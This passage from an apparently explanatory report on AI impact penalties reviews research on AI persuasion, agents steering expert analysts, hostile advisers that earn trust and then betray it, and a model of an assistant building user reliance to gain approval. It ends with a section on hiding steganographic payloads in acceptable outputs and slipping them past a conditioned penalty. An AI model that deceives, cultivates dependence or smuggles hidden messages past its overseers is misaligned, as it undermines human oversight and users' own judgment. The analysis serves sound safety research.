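The 2025 experiments also tested why some conversations persuade more. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1, even when the model knew the participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion.

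Of 466,769 fact-checked claims, 81% were accurate, but the conditions that persuaded best were often less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it was told to use information, and 78% of the time with the other strategies. However, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods may just be a by-product of producing many claims quickly. If so, removing every false sentence from an answer would preserve most of its persuasive effect.

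Readers do not seem to do this checking themselves. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims people received and their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

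The evidence is mixed on whether shorter AI messages are less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, an instruction to be brief cut the AI's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 on average, with no detectable loss of effect. Removing its facts and reasoned counterarguments did weaken the effect. The 2026 experiments cut length much further, from 294 words per message to 55, and also made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply. The effect fell by 4.2 points, from nearly 14 to a little under 10, and the number of factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Because the AI was slower as well as briefer, the result doesn't isolate the effect of length, but about 70% of the persuasive effect remained at roughly 350 words in all.

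### AI against professional persuaders

Those 2026 experiments mainly compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three studies, participants discussed one of ten UK policies for a median of 14 minutes. The table gives each human group's effect on opinion, compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

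| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average. But the coached debaters matched the AI when it had to write short, slow messages, which suggests that much of its lead comes from how much it can write in the time available.

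Many comparisons with ordinary campaigning support the same conclusion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that current models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

For an impact penalty, changes in what people do matter as well as changes in their opinions. In the fourth study of the 2026 series, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that text full of information is less effective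 at producing political action. An experiment that measures only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to which answers would get people to act.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. This fading makes the results less worrying for long-term public opinion, but it matters less when an answer leads to a single decision. If the council signs a contract for a bridge the week after it reads the summary, the town will still have the bridge even if the councillors change their minds in the spring.

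### Covert influence and the reader's attention

The people in these studies had agreed to discuss a topic with someone who was trying to convince them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, 3,160 participants had access to a chatbot. For some, it secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

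Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues add that 15 minutes of close attention is hard to get from people outside a paid survey.

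This is reassuring about mass persuasion but less so about an exempted output, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up. A council that asks for a summary of the bridge report has raised the subject itself and will presumably read the answer. The experiment does suggest that an agent would find it harder to influence people on matters they did not ask about, for example by slipping its views on the ferry into a summary about road repairs.

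The covert and open conditions differed in how much argument people received and how closely they attended to it, as well as in whether they knew about it, so the comparison also doesn't show that secrecy weakens arguments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers some evidence that awareness protects people. Merely labelling text as AI-written apparently does not, so it may matter whether readers also learn why the text might be slanted.

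### Expert readers and small choices

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether experts resist a slanted answer, using 50 professional analysts who specialize in finding cause and effect in data. Each analyst used an AI coding agent to evaluate a programme and recommend whether to continue it. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a news report on the study, the programme was a fictional advice service for farms. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, including how to measure productivity and which farms to count. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know that it had an assigned preference.

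The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among those who had already stated a preference, 60% switched if the agent argued for the other option, and only 6% switched if it agreed with them. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

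The agent also had an assigned preference about the final recommendation, but the direct effect of that preference was much less certain. It raised the probability of the favoured recommendation by 17 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). However, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory, but if the result is confirmed, an agent could influence a conclusion more through a few technical choices than by arguing for the conclusion itself.

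Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or the analysts simply deferred to it. They may have deferred because both options were reasonable and the choice wasn't worth an argument. For an impact penalty, though, deferring has the same consequences as being convinced. The study also provides little evidence about how experts respond to bad advice, because the agent had orders to give up its position if the data contradicted it.

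Each of those preferences was a choice between two options, but the agent needed a lot of text to argue for it. An agent ranking five reports needs almost no text, yet it can choose among 120 orders, and the reader may open only the first report. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) covers both ranking and conversation. Its 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a traditional search engine or an AI chat agent, without knowing that a fifth of the products were sponsored. None of the experiments with political messages or analysts isolates the effect of order alone, or of a few suggested words, so their effect sizes should not be applied to outputs that small.

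### From a shift in opinion to a decision

In the earlier bridge example, a letter raised the probability of a bridge from 0.05 to 0.90. Nothing in these experiments suggests that one page usually has that much power over a group of sceptical readers. But a small effect on each reader can have a large effect on a close vote. Suppose nine councillors decide independently and each has a 45% chance of voting for the bridge. The probability of a majority is then 0.38. If a summary raises each councillor's chance by 7 percentage points, about the size of the shift from a 200-word message, the probability of a majority rises to 0.55. If each councillor starts at 20%, the same shift raises it only from 0.02 to 0.07. (A 7-point change in opinion is not the same thing as a 7-point change in the chance of a yes vote, so this is only a rough guide.)

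Real councillors would also have more at stake than survey participants. Evidence from elections suggests that people can be harder to persuade when they care more or have firmer views, but that they can still be persuaded. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots shifted Donald Trump's supporters by almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one person in 25 in the US and one in 10 in the other two countries changed how they said they would vote, though nobody had to act on those answers. A council would normally also hear from the ferry company and its own staff, whereas participants in these experiments usually heard from one persuader.

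The largest gap in this evidence concerns the agent's aim, because researchers chose which side the persuasive models took and, in the analyst study, required honest arguments. An agent that gains from a particular outcome could choose which of its many readers to influence, and could stay neutral whenever a slanted answer might be noticed. Averages across thousands of participants don't measure such selective influence. The participants were also new to the AI, while the operators of a useful agent may rely on it more the longer they use it.

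## Instructions that people carry out, and reliance that grows with use

An agent can influence the world without changing anyone's opinion. If the town council has already decided to build its bridge, it needs a design, and builders will cut and weld the steel according to the drawings. A recipe, a piece of code or a travel plan works the same way. The reader only has to trust the output enough to use it, and then takes the actions that the agent could not take itself or would be penalized for.

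### A design with one consequential detail

Suppose the council asks an agent for the cheapest steel bridge that can carry a 40-tonne lorry, and the agent returns 60 pages of drawings. One page shows a small plate welded to the underside of each main girder, to hold a lighting cable. The weld makes it easier for a crack to start at that point. The bridge passes its load test on opening day, but it has a 30% chance of a serious failure within 25 years. With the cable clipped to the handrail instead, the chance would be 1%. (The numbers are invented.)

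Every measurement on the drawings is correct, and nobody has to believe anything false about ferries or budgets. The agent doesn't need a goal of making the bridge fail, either. If its goal rewards the lowest price among designs that pass the load test, it will include the weld if that saves a little money. The council's engineers might well catch this problem, because cracks at welds are familiar. A more capable agent could produce a design whose weak point depends on something they have no reason to examine, such as how two coatings react after ten winters.

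The conditioned penalty does not count any of this, because the builders would have built the same bridge if the random system had printed the same drawings.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe another exemption that handles the weld better. In their example, an agent recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random system picks one if the agent is off. If the chosen stock does better than all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty is then calculated taking the announcement, rather than the message, as given. Without the agent, the announcement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, so the agent only makes a lucky outcome more likely, and it is penalized for any other difference between the worlds with and without it.

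For the bridge, the announcement could be that it passed its load test, and an ordinary engineering firm could supply the design when the agent is off. If 1% of the firm's bridges that pass the test fail within 25 years, the agent's design is 29 percentage points more likely to fail, and the penalty counts that difference as long as the agent foresees it. But Armstrong and Levinstein want the announcement to have a reasonable chance of being made without the agent, so the method is better suited to tasks that people could have managed by themselves with some luck than to problems that nobody else can solve.

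### Advisers who want the player to lose

A person who cannot check a plan has to decide whether to trust its source. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed using chess to study this decision. A player gets advice from one of two oracles, both far better at chess than the player. One wants the player to win and the other wants the player to lose. The player knows how likely each oracle is but not which is giving the advice, and the hostile oracle is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. The experiment would test whether the player can do better by following only some of the advice than by ignoring it all.

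Miller and colleagues worked through some simpler games without building the oracles. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player doesn't know which. Following the oracle's advice improves the player's odds if the oracle has more than a 1 in 10 chance of being friendly, even if it is probably hostile. A player with nothing to lose should therefore take advice even from a source they mostly distrust.

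In a longer game, one door hides a great prize, one hides a small prize and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, one after the other. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first. A hostile oracle would never do that, because it would lose more by giving away the great prize than it could win back later. So the player learns from the first door whether to trust the advice about the second.

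Miller and colleagues then add a trap that goes off only if the player opens its door second. The trap does far more harm than the great prize does good, so a hostile oracle gains by giving away the prize and using the trust this earns to lead the player into the trap. A friendly oracle then has no way to show that it isn't hostile. For the council, two years of excellent road reports are therefore weak evidence about a bridge design if much more depends on the bridge than on all the reports together.

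*Chess as a Testing Grounds* also suggests a bridge game, in which the player designs a cheap bridge for a physics simulation and a hostile oracle proposes changes that look like improvements but introduce a hidden flaw. Its authors worry that the resulting plans would be dangerous, because a civil engineer might build from a mislabelled file.

*Deception Chess* describes a small 2023 trial of a similar idea, with people as the advisers. Alex, a fairly weak player, played against a chess program with advice from three stronger players. He knew that two of them were lying but not which two. He won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that the honest adviser was aphyer, who was in fact one of the liars. Aphyer had planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended first. Aphyer did once make up a threat to Alex's queen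 to steer him towards a weaker move, but the threat turned out to be real and the warning saved Alex from a blunder.

Alex had mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to come up with good ones. That is encouraging for anyone who has to check an agent's plans. But the skill gap was smaller than the organizers wanted, and in a second game a beginner with one honest and two lying advisers lost. Two games between hobbyists are very little evidence about a far more capable adviser.

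A malicious AI can also lie only when the lie is hard to notice. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) describes trivia teams in which an AI suggests answers to human players. A malicious AI gives the right answer when the whole team is right and a wrong one when the whole team is wrong. If the team is split, it may side with the players who are wrong. A player who knows the answer therefore sees a wrong suggestion only when some teammates have already made a mistake.

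People may also act on advice they know to be dishonest. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), two players each reported a die roll, and both earned money if their reports matched, from $0.50 each for a pair of ones to $3 each for a pair of sixes. Before reporting, the first player read advice from a person or an AI that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. AI-written advice could make people less honest, and a player can report a false six without changing any belief about the die.

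### Following advice in ordinary use

Those experiments put people in artificial situations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used other language models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read private chats. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. The users seemed to send the messages with little or no change, and kept coming back to ask what to say next. Some later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

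Sharma and colleagues use the term "action distortion" for cases where someone hands an AI a decision or action that involves their values and ends up acting against those values. They found signs that this had happened in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

This figure does not measure how often people follow AI advice, which they must do far more often. A programmer who runs Claude's code without reading it has followed it completely, but the study would normally count that as harmless technical help. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, against less than 1% in software development. For an impact penalty, software development could well be the riskier of the two, because a person usually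 understands a love letter before sending it, whereas a few lines in a long program can do something the user never thinks to check.

Expertise may not help as much as one would hope, since even the professional analysts described earlier usually took the AI agent's option.

Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. They also appeared to become more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

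### Agents that pay people

In these cases, people had asked for the instructions they carried out. An agent with a budget can also pay strangers to carry out its instructions. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a website, launched in February 2026, where AI agents can hire people for jobs such as deliveries and photography. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

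It is unclear how often agents hire people on their own. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from RentAHuman three weeks after its launch. About a third had come through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from the end of May, nearly all from the same site. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and the labels do not show who designed or supervised a task. Almost half of the 779 asked for physical-world action, but more than half had already been cancelled. A reporter who spent two days looking for work on the site earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Agents can therefore recruit people, but there is little evidence yet that they get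 much done this way.

How little the workers know matters more for an impact penalty. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see a description of the task but not its purpose. Of the 303 listings, 300 described the poster as human, including every one that came through the software channels. The median pay was $25 per worker, so splitting a plan into many small jobs need not cost much.

Ordinary construction already works a bit like this. One firm designs the bridge, another supplies the steel plates and a third welds them on, and perhaps none of them asks what the welds will do in 20 years. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that filters for such marketplaces must check combinations of harmless-looking steps. Checking combinations is much harder than screening one advertisement at a time, especially if the steps appear under different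 accounts.

A penalty would normally count hiring the agent does itself, but not hiring the council does by following a plan in the exempted output.

### Oberman's model of reliance

An instruction's influence depends on how readily people follow it, and that can change with use. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and could not find the way alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

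Oberman's model describes this habit with one number, ε, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If ε is 0, the adviser has no influence. If ε is 1, the adviser might as well be acting directly. From one round to the next, ε changes according to

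ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)).

The term (1 − δ)ε(t) is the reliance left over from the previous round, where δ is the share that fades each round. The other term is new reliance, where η measures how strongly a message builds dependence. It is 0 for a plain helpful answer and positive for a message that flatters the reader or encourages them to come back. The factor 1 − ε(t) is the share of the person's behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so the same message adds less when the person already relies heavily on the adviser.

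For example, if η is 0.1 and no reliance fades, two such messages raise ε from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19. If 5% of the reliance fades each round and the messages continue, ε levels off at η/(η + δ), which is two thirds.

The adviser earns approval from the user in every round, and it can choose between a plain answer and a message that builds reliance. The reliance-building message is slightly less useful, so it immediately lowers approval by c. But people who already defer to an adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so each round's approval also includes a bonus of αε. The adviser discounts approval k rounds from now by a factor of γ^k. A γ close to 1 represents a patient adviser, which in practice means an assistant with a long memory and a long relationship with its user.

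Building reliance is therefore an investment. One message raises ε by η(1 − ε), which increases the next round's approval by αη(1 − ε). The increase shrinks in every later round, both because reliance fades and because the adviser discounts the future. Added up over an endless relationship, it is worth

αηγ(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The investment pays if this is more than c. Starting from ε = 0, that happens when γ is above the threshold

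γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

At or below γ*, the adviser does best by always giving plain answers, and any existing reliance fades or stays where it is. Above γ*, if reliance doesn't fade, the best strategy is to build reliance in every round at first and then stop. The stopping point is

1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ),

where so little independent behaviour remains that another message would not repay its cost. As γ approaches 1, the stopping point also approaches 1, so a very patient adviser stops only when the person follows nearly all of its advice.

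### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

Oberman works through a case with α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, in which reliance does not fade during a session. In every round the person chooses between a hard task that they value and an easy one that they don't. On their own they would always choose the hard task, but the adviser always pushes them towards the easy one. The share of value they could lose is therefore ε.

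The adviser's discount factor of 0.95 is above the threshold γ* of about 0.909, so it is patient enough to build reliance. If the relationship never ends, the adviser loses 0.1 by sending a single reliance-building message and gains 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19 from it. By Oberman's formulas, the adviser would send 64 of these messages in a row, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time, and give plain answers from then on.

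Now suppose that the relationship comes in sessions and that reliance returns to 0 after each one. A message sent in the first round can earn extra approval only in the rounds that remain. With n rounds left, that approval is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

| Session length | Rounds left after the first | Value of the extra approval | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 14 | 0.0973 | 0.1 | −0.0027 |
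| 16 rounds | 15 | 0.1020 | 0.1 | +0.0020 |

A message sent later has even less time to produce a gain. So the adviser builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

The incentive to build reliance first appears when a session reaches 16 rounds, but at that length only the first reliance-building message is worthwhile, and it raises ε to just 1%. In a session of 50 rounds, that rises to 27 messages and an ε of about 24%. The length at which the incentive appears depends heavily on η. If each message raised reliance by 0.1 instead of 0.01, building reliance would already be worthwhile in sessions of three rounds. These numbers are illustrative, and choosing a safe session length would first require measuring η for real users.

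The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied give some support to Oberman's assumption that reliance brings approval. They may also point to a worse case, in which users prefer the dependence-building message itself. Then c is zero or negative, γ* falls to 0 or below, and even an impatient adviser gains from building reliance whenever another round follows.

### Why a check on each message misses it

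Suppose the operators let a message through only if it cannot shift the person's behaviour by more than the current ε. The person follows the advice in only a fraction ε of cases, so no message can change their behaviour in more cases than that, and every message passes.

A stricter limit on how far each message shifts behaviour would also miss the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was already going to do. An assistant might tell a driver to take the usual road and add that it was wise to ask. The driver takes the same route as they would have anyway, but is a little more likely to ask and obey the next day.

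Measuring ε once, before launch, doesn't solve this either, because a council that ignores the agent in January may follow half its advice by December. Oberman proves that no limit calculated only from the value of ε at launch, ignoring how patient the adviser is, can rule out an almost complete loss of control.

These results concern checks on how much a message changes behaviour now. A filter that looked for flattery would be a different kind of check, because it would try to estimate η. Measuring ε again every month would also be a different kind of check. Oberman excludes safeguards that adapt during use, so the proofs do not show that they fail.

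### Caps and resets

Oberman examines two safeguards that the conversation cannot change. A cap keeps ε below a fixed level. For instance, the council might give the agent only one in ten of its design contracts and have its own staff handle the rest without seeing the agent's advice. A reset returns ε to a low level after a set number of rounds.

A cap limits how much the person can lose, compared with what they could have secured on their own, even with the worst possible adviser. If each round is worth at most 1, the loss is at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.95, all future rounds together are worth at most 20. A 1% cap then limits the loss to 4, but a 5% cap only limits it to 20, the whole possible value. The general limit is this loose because one bad instruction could spoil every later round. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, each choice affects only its own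 round, so a 5% cap limits the loss to 5%.

With the cap, the adviser still has a reason to build reliance if there is room below it. Frequent enough resets remove that reason, as in the 15-round sessions, but they don't firmly limit how high ε can go during a session. An adviser that built reliance for some other reason, with an η of 0.2, could raise ε from 0 to about 96% by the last of 15 rounds.

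Resetting reliance may also be difficult. An operator can erase an assistant's memory of its user, but ε describes the user's habits, and erasing that memory will not make the driver who has stopped checking directions start again. Oberman allows for a starting level above 0 after each reset, and a trusting user's level could be high at the start of every session.

Neither safeguard undoes what the adviser has already brought about. If the council has built the bridge with the bad weld, it still has that bridge after it stops taking the agent's advice. Oberman shows the problem with a world that has one good state and one bad state, where nobody can leave the bad state. Suppose a cap holds ε at 5% and the adviser always pushes towards the bad state. After t rounds the world is still in the good state with probability 0.95^t, which is about 8% after 50 rounds. Low reliance only delays the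 damage here, and resets fail in the same way. The cap does limit total losses if future losses are discounted from the day of launch, because much of the damage comes late, but discounting doesn't reduce the harm to the people who live through it.

Both safeguards can also make the AI less useful, because a cap limits good advice as much as bad and a reset discards context that the user may need.

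### What the model leaves out

Real readers often neither obey a message nor ignore it, but the model allows only those two responses. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave players AI advice in a dozen games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and found that just reading the advice could help players who did not follow it. This influence can do good, but it means that a low ε does not prove that the advice has little effect.

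In the model, bad advice never lowers trust, though a council would presumably look for another designer if its first bridge collapsed. This omission makes sense in a worst-case analysis, because a careful adviser could avoid obvious failures, but it makes the model less useful for predicting what ordinary assistants will do. The model also uses a single ε for all subjects, although people may trust an assistant with spelling but not with medicine.

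Some of the omissions make the model too optimistic. In the model, people remain as capable as they were before they had the adviser, but the driver in the example has forgotten the way, and a reset would not bring that knowledge back. The model also keeps the person's wants fixed, so it doesn't cover an adviser that changes what people want.

### An adviser with an impact penalty

Oberman's adviser earns approval and has no impact penalty. Adding the conditioned penalty would change little, because R excludes the effects of the messages, including any reliance they create. Whether building reliance benefits the agent depends only on its goal u.

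The thresholds apply unchanged if u adds up approval over many rounds. If u rewards only one correct pair of laser coordinates, later reliance earns nothing, so α is 0. Even with no fading, γ* then rises to 1, which no agent that discounts the future can exceed. A goal that rewards accurate forecasts could restore the motive, since people who act on a forecast sometimes make it come true.

A penalty that counted reliance could directly remove the motive to build it. In the endless version of Oberman's example, the first reliance-building message gains the adviser 0.09 overall and raises ε by 0.01, so a penalty of more than 9 per unit of ε would outweigh that gain. The agent would have to predict the change in ε correctly, and the designer would again have to find the right weight, but without knowing α, c or η.

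An agent may end up with a great deal of influence even if it has nothing to gain from it. The model sets η to 0 for plain answers, but Oberman's driver stopped checking the directions because they were usually right. If good answers also build reliance, ε rises even when the agent has no reason to raise it, so shortening the sessions to remove that reason would not stop the increase. A council that has received 40 sound designs from an agent may not look closely at the welds in the next one.

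## Hidden payloads in an acceptable output

A hidden payload works through content that the overseers do not notice. This differs from a persuasive summary or a bridge drawing, which works through what its readers can see, even if they miss something important. A hidden payload needs room in the output and a receiver that can use it.

### Spare capacity

An agent can hide a payload in its output when several outputs would do the task equally well. The spare capacity for the payload, in bits, is log2 of the number of equally acceptable outputs. Two acceptable outputs give one bit, and each doubling adds another.

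Suppose the laser needs each coordinate to four digits and the agent gives eight. The laser hits the asteroid whatever the last four digits are, so the agent can choose them in 10,000 ways. That leaves log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, of spare capacity per coordinate and 26.6 bits for the pair. The operators asked the agent because they could not calculate the aim themselves, so they cannot tell whether the extra digits match the exact aim point.

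A question with one correct answer in one fixed format leaves no spare capacity in the content, because log2(1) is 0. If the operators ask for the 500th prime number in plain digits, an agent that answers correctly can write only one thing. It could still convey something by answering late, or by answering wrongly if it is willing to fail the task.

A page of prose leaves far more room for a hidden payload. In the council example, the agent had almost 400 acceptable ways to choose six findings, so its choice can carry about 8.6 bits. If it can also put the findings in any order, the order adds 9.5 bits. If the page has 60 places where either of two words would do, those add another 60 bits. The total is about 78 bits, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 acceptable versions of one page.

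How much a few bits matter depends on what the receiver already knows. Thirteen bits cannot describe a weapon, but they can pick out one entry in a list of about 8,000 that the receiver already has. Small amounts also add up, so a cap on bits has to cover repeated use. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen doubts that a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret for long even if it leaked at one bit per second. At 26.6 bits per answer, the laser agent could leak such a key in 20 answers.

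### The prisoners' problem

The theory of such channels began with arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that the Soviet side would have needed digitally signed messages that it could verify and the Americans could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that the signatures could carry undetectable messages. Identifying one silo out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, so even a tiny channel could have revealed a missile's location.

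*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a host country that can decrypt every message and confirm that it contains only the agreed text. Even then, if the same text can be sent in more than one valid form, the choice of form can convey extra information to an informed receiver. In the signature schemes Simmons examined, this hidden channel could carry as much information as the open one. He later generalized the point to any redundancy that designers add to a message, for instance to correct errors, because redundancy can create spare capacity.

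Simmons framed the situation as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through a warden, who reads every message and delivers only those that look harmless. To plan an escape, they have to hide the plan inside an innocent-looking message, a technique called steganography. Encryption alone would not help, because an unreadable message would show the warden that they have a secret. *On the limits of steganography* adds the standard assumption that the warden knows the hiding method, so the prisoners' security depends entirely on a secret key they share.

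### When nobody can detect a message

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave this a mathematical definition. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether it came from an innocent sender or from one with something to hide. Cachin measures how far apart the two possibilities are with the relative entropy

D = Σ P_C(m) log2(P_C(m) / P_S(m)).

P_C(m) is the probability that an innocent sender sends message m, P_S(m) is the probability that a sender with a payload does, and the sum runs over all messages. If the two distributions are identical, D is 0 and the warden can do no better than guess. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure.

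Suppose innocent coordinates end in an even digit 50% of the time and coordinates with a payload do so 60% of the time, with no other difference. D is then about 0.029 bits, and the warden learns almost nothing from a single coordinate. But a warden who collects 300 independent coordinates and accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation will miss the payload only about 3% of the time.

One of Cachin's examples closely resembles spare capacity. A sender has a set of images that look the same to the eye and sends one at random, whether or not there is anything to hide. The random choice matters because if innocent senders always sent the same image, any other image would look suspicious. Random extra digits would stand out in the same way if honest agents always filled those places with zeros.

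Cachin also warns that random-looking bits are perfectly secure under the definition if innocent messages are random too, even though no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The definition is therefore only as good as the warden's model of innocent messages, and for an AI agent there may be no such model. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that building one for a language model's written reasoning would be circular, because someone would first have to know which samples contained nothing hidden.

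### Who could use a payload

Cachin's model requires the receiver to extract some information from the message. If nobody can do that, the extra digits of a coordinate are noise. A payload hidden in an exempted output is therefore dangerous only if some receiver obtains the output, extracts the payload and acts on it.

The prisoners could agree on a key before the warden locked them up, but an agent that has been in a sealed box since it started has had no chance to agree on one with an accomplice outside. A more plausible accomplice is someone who tampered with the agent while building it, perhaps to get confidential council documents out through public summaries.

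A later AI system could find the payload in an archive. If that system were a copy of the agent, the two might arrive at the same scheme without communicating. This threat requires a later system that would act on the payload, and such a system would probably be dangerous anyway. A simpler case involves the same agent in a later session. If operators erase its memory but then show it its old reports, they might restore some of what they erased.

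Software that processes the output could also receive a hidden payload. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examined how to stop a program from leaking information while it runs, including through legitimate outputs such as a customer's bill. An exempted output fits what Millen calls information hiding, in which the parties may communicate about permitted subjects but one of them slips in something else. Millen separates this version of the problem from covert channels, which connect programs that are not allowed to communicate at all.

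Millen says covert channels are hard to exploit because an attacker has to plant one program that finds and leaks the data and run a cooperating program at the other end, without setting off any alarms. But an agent that knew about a flaw in the receiving software would not need an accomplice or a shared key. For example, if the laser's control program mishandles certain numbers, the right digits could make it do something its designers never intended.

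The remaining candidate is a model that developers train on the output. The training process extracts the payload, even if the developers don't know it exists.

### What the conditioned penalty counts

The message O in Armstrong and Levinstein's conditioned penalty includes every digit, whether or not the laser needs it. Suppose certain extra digits would trigger a flaw and shut down a power station with probability 0.8. The same digits would be just as likely to cause the shutdown if they came from the random system, so the penalty is 0, as with the letter to the council.

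The penalty is no longer 0 if the receiver can read the payload only because the agent ran. Suppose the agent first radios the key to an accomplice. In the comparison world the agent never started, so the accomplice has no key and the same digits cause a shutdown with a probability of, say, 0.01. The penalty is then 0.79, which discourages the agent from recruiting a receiver by means other than its exempted output, but not from using one that already exists. If the agent can send the key in an earlier exempted message, and the penalty also takes that message as given, the penalty falls back to 0.

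Armstrong and Levinstein argue that their two-agent version of the laser task prevents an agent from "sneaking something dangerous into the coordinates". Each agent supplies one coordinate and calculates its penalty as if the other agent were off. Without the other coordinate, the laser would miss, so a correct coordinate has little impact and needs no exemption. If one agent's coordinate could shut down the power station by itself, that agent would be penalized. A payload that worked only when both coordinates arrived would escape both penalties, but neither agent would expect to gain from it, because each plans as if the other coordinate will not arrive.

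### Comparing what two readers can do

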